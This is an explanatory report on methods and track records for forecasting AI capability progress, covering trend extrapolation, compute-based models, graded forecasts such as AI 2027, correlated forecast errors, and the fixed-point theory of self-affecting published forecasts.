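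A large jump can also appear in a field where people were not looking for one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, while Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a much smaller gain on a coding test, from 56.3% to 69.9%. Gains on tests like these don't guarantee a jump in useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

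A forecast of "a jump in AI capabilities" is too vague to check unless it specifies the measure, the harness and the earlier trend.

### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a past trend. The trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete (the time horizon) is exponential. If the horizon is H today and doubles every d days, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t days.

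METR, the organisation that measures these horizons, reported in January 2026 that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In one year, a hypothetical five-hour horizon would grow to about 86 hours at the faster rate and about 18 hours at the slower one.

| | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
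| Growth in a year | 17-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Horizon after a year | 86 hours | 18 hours |
| Time until the horizon reaches 160 hours, a month of full-time work | 15 months | 32 months |

Both rates come from the same data, so the forecaster's choice of starting year changes a forecast one year ahead by a factor of almost five. Errors in single measurements matter much less. In March 2026 METR corrected its model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but at the faster rate an error of that size shifts the forecast by only about a month.

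A more serious problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. In the example, both forecasts pass 16 hours within a year, so the test could not show which was right or whether a jump had occurred at that level. METR would first need to add longer tasks, and these might account for some of the change in the next reading.

Epoch AI's ECI line avoids this ceiling for now, because harder benchmarks can be added to the index as models approach the maximum score on older ones. The line is at 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record model. Publishing the range in advance makes a jump easier to recognise, because if the next record were 180, nobody would need to argue afterwards about which baseline to use. But a straight line can't predict a jump, so it can only help identify one after it has happened.

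### Models with causes in them

Compute-based models predict capability from its inputs rather than from the date. They usually combine compute and algorithmic efficiency into effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At the lower growth rate, effective compute grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. If the ECI rises by 14 points over the same period, each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to roughly 10 points.

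This conversion from compute to capability changed when reasoning models arrived. ECI progress more than doubled in speed, even though OpenAI's compute grew at a steady rate of about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 and the growth of the world's new compute slowed after 2023. If compute had been growing at similar rates before, a model fitted in mid-2024 would have predicted a gain of only 4 or 5 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. Its forecast for 2026 could have been right about compute but much too low on capability. The main change was in how developers used compute, both in training and while the model answers.

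Models of AI-assisted research add a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so they can predict an acceleration that is not yet visible in the data. The AI Futures Project's simplest version starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It assumes that the extra speed (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially. The model estimates when uplift will reach the threshold for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and a threshold uplift of 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

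The answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody measures well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Those figures cover all research work instead of just coding, but if they are put into the same formula, a factor of 1.9 gives 22 months and a factor of 3 gives 16. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that the extra speed doubles every three and a half months instead of five, in which case a factor of 2 would give 15 months.

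The fourth method, expert judgement, is hard to separate from the others, because experts choose their inputs and then adjust the results. Eli Lifland's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, to allow for errors and obstacles the model left out. Experts can use evidence that has no trend line yet, such as a rumour about a new training method, but it is often impossible to tell afterwards which piece of evidence they got right.

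### From new chips to a new capability

A forecast of chip supply can be an input to a compute-based model, but several steps separate a chip from a capability, and each adds uncertainty. The first step, delivery and installation, takes a few weeks to a few months and is fairly predictable.

The second is the share of compute that goes to a single laboratory. Epoch AI had good evidence of this share for only some of the five leading laboratories at the end of 2025.

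| Laboratory | Millions of H100e, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | probably just under 2 | A guess of slightly under half of Google's 4 million in operation |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | An internal OpenAI memo, and chips at an Amazon campus |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 | Its two Memphis data centres |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | probably below OpenAI | Meta's 2.3 million, shared with other uses |

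These figures leave out some of the compute that cloud companies use to run the laboratories' models for their own customers. Including it might add about 25% to OpenAI's total and a similar proportion to Anthropic's.

A company's share of compute can change quickly without any change in total supply. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. That was equal to as much as 30% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and no forecast of chip production could have included it.

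The laboratory then divides its compute between research, training and serving customers. Outsiders see this division only occasionally, and it can change with demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and serving those customers uses chips that could otherwise train models. According to outside estimates, Meta split its compute roughly evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, before it shifted its priorities towards frontier AI.

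In the figures above, algorithmic efficiency accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Even a perfect forecast of a laboratory's training compute would therefore leave out the larger part of that growth.

The last step in a forecast is to estimate timing. A large training run takes months, followed by further training, testing and a decision about whether to release the model. OpenAI, for example, abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Live Science reports. Laboratories also use models before the public sees them, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was for an unreleased internal model. A jump can therefore have one date inside the laboratory and another on the public charts.

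An error in a supply forecast may have little effect on a capability forecast. Suppose a laboratory plans to quadruple its compute in a year but, because of a chip shortage, only triples it. At 10 points for each tenfold increase, the shortfall lowers its expected score by about 1.2 ECI points, or roughly a month of progress. This estimate is probably too low, because less compute also means fewer experiments and slower algorithmic progress. But even a loss two or three times as large would be within the prediction range for a single model.

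Supply forecasts therefore help predict the pace of progress over several years, especially if a shortage lasts and the losses add up. They help much less when a forecaster has to say which laboratory will get the chips, and hardly at all in predicting the month in which a new capability will appear.

### Dates and slopes

None of these methods has been documented to predict the date of a jump. Forecasts of slopes have a better record. The ECI line's estimate for Astra was close, although it reached only three months beyond the last model in the fit.

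Even the date of a past jump can be hard to establish. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the ECI began to rise faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI dated a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

For its 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and testing it on later data, mainly up to six months ahead. On the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best. This method describes the jump well but could not have predicted it, because it requires knowing which models are reasoning models, and there were none in the summer of 2024. Several smoothly accelerating curves, which have no jump, did almost as well, so the data do not show whether progress jumped or sped up smoothly.

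People inside a laboratory can sometimes forecast a jump better than outsiders, because they see the results of a new training method months before the jump reaches a public benchmark. Their forecasts are private, though, and depend more on access than on forecasting method.

Outsiders can still estimate how often jumps happen. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI record rose 17 times, and only o1 was clearly outside the range projected from the earlier trend. That suggests each new record has about a 6% chance of being a jump. At the recent rate of seven records a year, the chance of at least one jump in the next year would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35%. Because this estimate rests on a single jump, the true figure could be anywhere from a few per cent to well over half.

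## How accurate capability forecasts have been

One past jump is too little evidence to show who can forecast the next one. Forecasts of ordinary progress are easier to check, because people have published dated predictions of test scores, revenue and risk levels, and some of the dates have passed. Most of these records cover only one year.

### The AI 2025 survey

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers. Most of the 421 forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About 73% reported experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

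Seven questions asked for a number. Forecasters could also add an 80% interval.

| Question | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
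| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but the FrontierMath forecasts were less accurate than they look, because the near-perfect overall figure combines answers that were too low with answers that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median answer before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median answer after it was around 10% above.

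Flawed tests may partly explain the forecast miss on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the tests in training, might score only about 84%, below the 88% that forecasters predicted. The 84% is not a hard ceiling, because Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

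The forecasts missed by the most on revenue, partly because the survey used an outdated starting value. That value, $4.7 billion, was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated figure therefore made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.36. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from unexpectedly fast growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

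Forecasters also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own rating of each of four risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so nobody could score that forecast.

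Forecasters' 80% intervals were fairly well calibrated, with about 77% of the 906 intervals containing the result. But all 906 concern the same seven results, so they are much weaker evidence than 906 independent forecasts would be.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, came third out of the 421 forecasters. She overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue prediction of about $17 billion was little better than the median and too low by a factor of nearly two. Her high rank despite that error shows that most forecasters also missed the revenue boom.

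### Expert panels and Metaculus

Forecasts made three years ahead did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

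| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so caution about technology alone does not explain their AI forecasts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

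Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, but a skilled AI forecaster should still at least be able to beat trend extrapolation.

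The institute now surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public every month, using the design described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 it repeated a question about AGI from the panel's first survey. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

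Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has earlier dates and looser definitions. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Metaculus's median forecast was February 2028 for "weakly general" AI and July 2033 for a fuller version. By late July, the site's question list showed August 2028 and October 2032.

The median date for weakly general AI may have moved later because time passed, not because forecasters became more sceptical. If they think AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given month, each month without it moves the median date back by a month. Five or six months had passed, so this effect alone could explain a delay of about six months. The date for the fuller version moved nine months earlier despite this effect, which suggests that forecasters changed their minds. Neither question has resolved, so the accuracy of these dates can't be measured yet.

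AI researchers' survey forecasts can change even faster. A 2023 survey, with 1,714 answers to the question, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The same survey had given 2060 a year earlier. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that respondents did not hold firm views about the date.

### The grading of AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with the state of AI at the end of 2025 and concluded that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

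The pace multiplier is the actual progress over a period divided by the progress in the AI 2027 scenario over the same period. AI 2027 was published in April 2025, about nine months before the comparison. A multiplier of 0.65 means that actual progress in those nine months matched about six months of the scenario, which is the level the scenario reached at the end of September.

Progress matched the pace predicted in AI 2027 much more closely on some measures than on others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months, compared with two months in the scenario. That is roughly a third of the predicted pace, though the AI 2027 team's own calculation gave 44%. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025,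 but it reached only 74.5%.

The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category and then across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 concern compute, which was mostly on pace.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seven compute predictions are each at 1.0x, while the other eight, two in each of four categories, average 0.55x. The direct average is (7 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.55) ÷ 15 = 0.76x. If each category counts equally, compute has a fifth of the weight, and the average is (1.0 + 4 × 0.55) ÷ 5 = 0.64x. The median is the eighth-highest of the 15 values. If the seven compute values are the highest, the median is the highest of the other eight, so it can be high even when most of those eight are low.

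The team prefers the category average because its main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. That is a good reason to use 65% when estimating how fast capabilities are advancing. The direct average seems just as fair a measure of how well the team forecasts, since the compute predictions could have failed too. The choice changes the projected dates considerably. In AI 2027, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence spans the year 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 84%, from about spring 2027 to mid-2028.

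A graphing error had a similar effect on the grade for time horizons. The team had published a graph of how time horizons would grow if AI 2027 came true, and later found that it had drawn the curve wrongly. The published curve climbs about 1.6 times as fast as the one the team's April 2025 model actually produces. Over nine months, METR's measured horizon at 80% success moved at 1.04x the pace of the correct curve but only 0.66x the pace of the published one. The first result counts in the model's favor, but readers in 2025 saw the graph, so the public forecast should presumably be graded on the published curve.

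The worst grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a trial in which experienced developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project says it later lowered its estimate for early 2025, and that its estimate for late 2025 is about where it had originally put the starting point. In an invented example, the team first estimates the speed-up at 1.2x and predicts 1.4x by the end of the year, but later decides that it rose from 1.0x to 1.2x. Measured from the original starting point, that counts as no progress, even though the speed-up rose by the predicted amount.

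AI 2027 predicted that the speed-up would reach 1.9x by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was about 1.9x, so the prediction may now be on track, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which is an obvious weakness, but they published the individual grades and chose an averaging method that lowered their score. Their qualitative grades could more easily be too generous. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but noted that one passage was already true when they published it. They also conceded that they had clearly overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals. It is three to nine months in the scenario, but they put the real lead among American companies at no more than two months.

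In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. Some of the increase came from rapid growth in revenue and valuations since the earlier estimate. But the team had also changed the set of predictions, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. The increase therefore does not show how much progress sped up during 2026.

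### Outside checks

Other people have graded the same predictions differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from autumn 2025, reports that AI systems scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the predicted 85%, while the forecasters' own grading used 74.5%. The review probably included models released after the summer, although the prediction was for mid-2025.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote the original timelines forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, so its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is only partly an outside check. FutureSearch was the most cautious contributor, with a median forecast of 2032 for a superhuman coder, an AI that codes better than the best engineers at a leading company. During 2025 the other forecasters moved their dates closer to FutureSearch's. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR's time horizons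 were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch moved its date to 2031.

FutureSearch based its own change largely on resemblances between AI 2027 and the news. For example, a model in the scenario that is trained to write code is also good at hacking, and Anthropic reported the same of Claude Mythos Preview. That is a reasonable match, but others are looser. In the scenario, officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027, and FutureSearch matches this to the US government's attempt in 2026 to bar Anthropic from federal contracts. A reader who looks for matches after the event will find some in a story with hundreds of details. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many details were right.

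Grades for "Situational Awareness" have a similar problem. In this June 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A scorecard published two years later sorted the essays' main predictions as follows.

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Compute and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
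| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of the projection |
| Open models fade and secret algorithms protect the US lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A US government AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| Intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Three of the four predictions with a verdict were judged right, which is a good score, but these four were the closest to existing trends. The claims that made the essay famous have no verdict yet. The one "wrong" verdict is disputed. The grader argued that open models were only three to six months behind the best private ones, but a commenter replied that they were much further behind and that investors clearly believed private models had an advantage. Readers also disputed this point under an earlier evaluation, *How did Leo do?* (Harris, 2026).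 The scorecard left out the essay's revenue forecast, which was too optimistic at that point.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record, with 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. It graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count as failures and 67% if they count as successes. For the ten predictions from 2025, the corresponding rates are 20% and 70%. These rates are weak evidence about skill because the predictions had no stated probabilities, and a forecaster can raise her hit rate by making safer predictions.

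### Why ten questions can count as two or three

Answers to questions about AI progress tend to be high or low together, because one strong model can raise many scores at once. When o3 was announced, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 55% to 72%. A forecaster who did not expect o3 would have underestimated both scores for the same reason.

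A standard formula shows how much evidence this removes. If a forecaster answers n questions, her errors are typically the same size on each, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then her average error is as reliable as an average over this many independent questions:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For ten questions with a correlation of 0.3, that is 10 ÷ 3.7, or 2.7.

| Correlation between errors | Ten questions count as | A hundred questions count as |
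|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Adding more questions from the same year soon adds little information. If benchmarks from one year have a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand of them would be equivalent to fewer than four independent benchmarks. A second year would help more, because it brings new models and new surprises.

Suppose a forecaster's average error over ten questions is half the size of her typical error on a single question. If her errors are independent, this average is 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence of a real bias. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, it is only 0.8 standard errors from zero and could easily be luck.

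Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI forecasts. It is probably well below 1, because the benchmark errors in the AI 2025 survey went in both directions. But in the 2022 tournament, all four AI outcomes were surprisingly high. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be very strong evidence against their view of AI. If the four were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That would still count against them, but a good forecaster could have one such result in a career.

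### Tests, wording and fame

Some predictions can't be meaningfully graded because the test changes after they are made. OSWorld's maintainers update it continuously, and an update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36% on the revised version, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%, so no single correction would make the old and new scores comparable.

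Other tests become too easy for newer models. AI 2027's pace implies a time horizon of about three working weeks, at 80% success, by the end of 2026, according to its team's April 2025 model. METR considers its time horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it may be impossible to grade this prediction properly.

Vague claims are even harder to check. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a test. The prediction would count as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously cannot automate AI research, other remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. Anthropic gave no probability, so Redwood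 Research assumes it meant about 50%. Redwood's own estimate is around 6%.

Redwood also worked out what should happen earlier if Anthropic's forecast were right. In its timeline, AI speeds up research engineers about fivefold by September 2026. METR's November estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was well below that. The estimate covers more than engineering, but it suggests that Anthropic was behind this schedule. Redwood's own reference point was too low. In late 2025, Redwood read METR's trend as pointing to a 16-hour time horizon, at 50% success, by the end of 2026, but the best measured figure was already about 12 hours in February 2026.

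Even a carefully worded forecast can require judgement to score. For 2026, Cotra grouped ten tasks in pairs and gave AI about an 80% chance of achieving the easier task in each pair and about a 20% chance of achieving the harder one. One task is to play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. She scored progress on the forecasts that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), delegating much of the work to two AI models.

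Fame also distorts forecasting records. Suppose 200 people each publish a detailed two-year forecast, and each has a 5% chance of looking impressive through luck alone. About ten will, and readers will remember those ten and forget the rest. Kokotajlo became known partly for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario that people admired after later events resembled it, so selection may partly explain that record. AI 2027 and "Situational Awareness" are fairer tests because both were famous before anyone knew how they would turn out. The AI 2025 survey and the 2022 tournament avoid the problem because their scores cover everyone who took part.

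### From one year to five

A one-year forecast mostly tests whether the forecaster has the current growth rate right. Over five years the rate itself can change, and small errors compound. For example, Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive, assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the actual rate at 200%, though he says the model came close on spending and on the price of compute. His retrospective is quoted in the discussion under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading.

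After one year, that error would leave effective compute too low by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.3. Compounded over five years, the factor would be about 65. Because measurements of algorithmic progress are so uncertain, someone checking the model after a year might have judged it roughly right, even though the same error was enough to ruin its long-run forecast.

The records fit this pattern, since benchmark forecasts were good over one year and poor over three. But the forecasts also differed in ways other than horizon. Respondents to the 2025 survey were unusually convinced that AI would progress quickly, and they had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out after the tournament ended. In politics, where the records are longer, Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

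People who expect AGI early have not clearly done better on near-term questions. In the AI 2025 survey, those who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. This group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with +0.059 for those with later dates, on a leaderboard scale where higher is better and scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). Everyone also faced the same five results, so a slightly different year could have favoured the other group.

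The two groups may also have a disagreement that benchmarks cannot settle. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expect AGI at very different times, largely because Erdil thinks benchmark scores are a poor guide to how close AGI is. Two people who differ in this way could make identical forecasts for next year's scores and still expect AGI decades apart. Similarly, accurate trend-based predictions for 2025 and 2026 would be weak evidence for the leap that AI 2027 describes in 2027.

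In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved near-term questions and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. Nobody knows yet whose long-term views are right, so this does not show that accurate short-term forecasters are bad at long-term forecasting. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

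## When a published forecast can still be correct

Past accuracy is a fair test of a forecaster only if publishing the forecasts did not change the outcomes. Economists have disagreed since the 1920s about whether a forecast that changes the outcome can come true except by luck.

### Morgenstern's argument

Oskar Morgenstern wrote his 1928 book on economic forecasting during a stay at Harvard. The Harvard Economic Service was then predicting business conditions from a set of curves. According to Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern dismissed the curves because he thought an economy was too complex to show regular patterns. He also thought that business forecasting, as then practised, was impossible in principle.

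In *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, Robert Leonard (2010) sets out three arguments against economic forecasting. The first is that economic data are too few and too mixed to support statistical inference. The second is that the processes behind prices follow only loose laws. The third is that people react to a published forecast in ways that make it false.

Only the argument about people depends on publication. It has four steps:

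1. A forecaster with authority publishes a figure, and people believe it.
2. Their decisions depend on what they expect, so some of them decide differently.
3. Those decisions change the quantity that the figure describes.
4. The outcome therefore differs from the forecast.

The first three steps are plausible for a well-known forecast, but the fourth does not follow from them. A forecast can change the outcome and still be correct if the forecaster allowed for that change when choosing the figure.

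Morgenstern answered that people would see through the allowance. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes can take the train to Dover or get off at an earlier stop. If Moriarty expects Dover, Holmes should get off early, but if Moriarty foresees that, Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Morgenstern called this "an insoluble paradox" and thought it became worse with more than two people.

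Two differences weaken the comparison. Holmes wants Moriarty to guess wrong, whereas a company buying chips does not care whether an analyst is right. The second difference, which turned out to matter more, is that Holmes has just two options, while a buyer can order slightly more or slightly less.

### The 1954 reply

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) examines whether a forecast of a market price can still be correct after people react to its publication. Herbert Simon examined the same problem that year for elections, where a published poll can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both papers describe people's reaction with a response function R, which gives the outcome R(f) that follows from publishing a forecast f. A published forecast is correct if f = R(f), which makes f a fixed point of R.

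They proved that at least one fixed point exists if the forecast and the outcome lie in the same bounded range and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof for a single quantity is short. Suppose the quantity lies between 0 and 1, like a shortage measured as a share of demand, and let g(f) = R(f) − f be the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast.

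- If f = 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so g(0) ≥ 0.
- If f = 1, the outcome cannot be higher than the forecast, so g(1) ≤ 0.
- R has no jumps, so g has none either. To get from zero or above to zero or below without a jump, g must equal zero somewhere, and at that point R(f) = f.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the same argument with a square and its diagonal. A line drawn from the left side to the right side, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to touch the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several linked quantities, such as the prices of different chips.

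A fixed point also ends Morgenstern's chain of guesses. The published figure is what will happen after readers react to it, so readers who realise that the analyst has allowed for their reaction have no reason to change their plans again.

The theorem does not address Morgenstern's complaints about poor data and loose laws, as Grunberg and Modigliani accepted. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) quotes their conclusion that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction. A forecaster who cannot predict what would happen if she kept her forecast private usually cannot predict what will happen if she publishes it.

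### A chip shortage with a fixed point, and one without

Suppose, with invented numbers, that chips will fall 30% short of demand next year if nobody publishes a forecast. If an analyst publishes a forecast f, chipmakers add capacity in proportion to it, and the shortage becomes

R(f) = 0.30 − 0.5f

with a minimum of zero. Her private forecast of 30% is right as long as she keeps it to herself. If she publishes it, chipmakers respond and the shortage is only 0.30 − 0.15 = 15%. To find a figure that stays correct, she solves f = 0.30 − 0.5f, which gives f = 20%. If she publishes 20%, the shortage is 20%.

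In another invented market, buyers react more strongly than chipmakers. Buyers hoard chips when they expect scarcity, so publishing a forecast of a shortage makes the shortage worse, and R(f) = 0.10 + 0.5f.

| Response to the forecast | Shortage with no published forecast | Shortage if the analyst publishes that figure | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers add supply: 0.30 − 0.5f | 30% | 15% | 20% |
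| Buyers hoard: 0.10 + 0.5f | 10% | 15% | 20% |

In both markets, the analyst can publish a forecast of 20% and be exactly right. Publication cuts the shortage by a third in the first market and doubles it in the second. Someone who saw only the forecast and the result could not tell the two markets apart.

There may be no correct forecast to publish if the response to forecasts changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose the shortage will be 30% without government intervention and 10% with it, and the government intervenes only if the published forecast is above 25%. Any forecast up to 25% is then too low, because the shortage will be 30%, and any higher forecast is too high, because the shortage will be 10%.

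The theorem assumes a continuous response, and the government's response here is not continuous, so this example doesn't contradict it. If the government instead increased its help steadily as the forecast rose from 24% to 26%, the shortage would fall smoothly from 30% to 10%, and a forecast of about 24.5% would be correct. Continuity is a reasonable assumption for many small buyers with different thresholds, because their combined response is close to smooth. It is much less safe when one government or one very large customer decides. The analyst could then still publish two conditional forecasts, 30% without intervention and 10% with it, and both would be right.

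### Finding the figure by trial and error

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. An analyst who knows the response function can solve the equation. If she doesn't know it, she might publish a forecast, observe the shortage and publish that figure next time. The table shows what happens in the two markets above and in a third, where chipmakers react three times as strongly as in the first. All three have a fixed point at 20%, and the analyst starts from 30% in each.

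| Forecast | 0.30 − 0.5f | 0.10 + 0.5f | 0.50 − 1.5f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 15% | 25% | 5% |
| Third | 22.5% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
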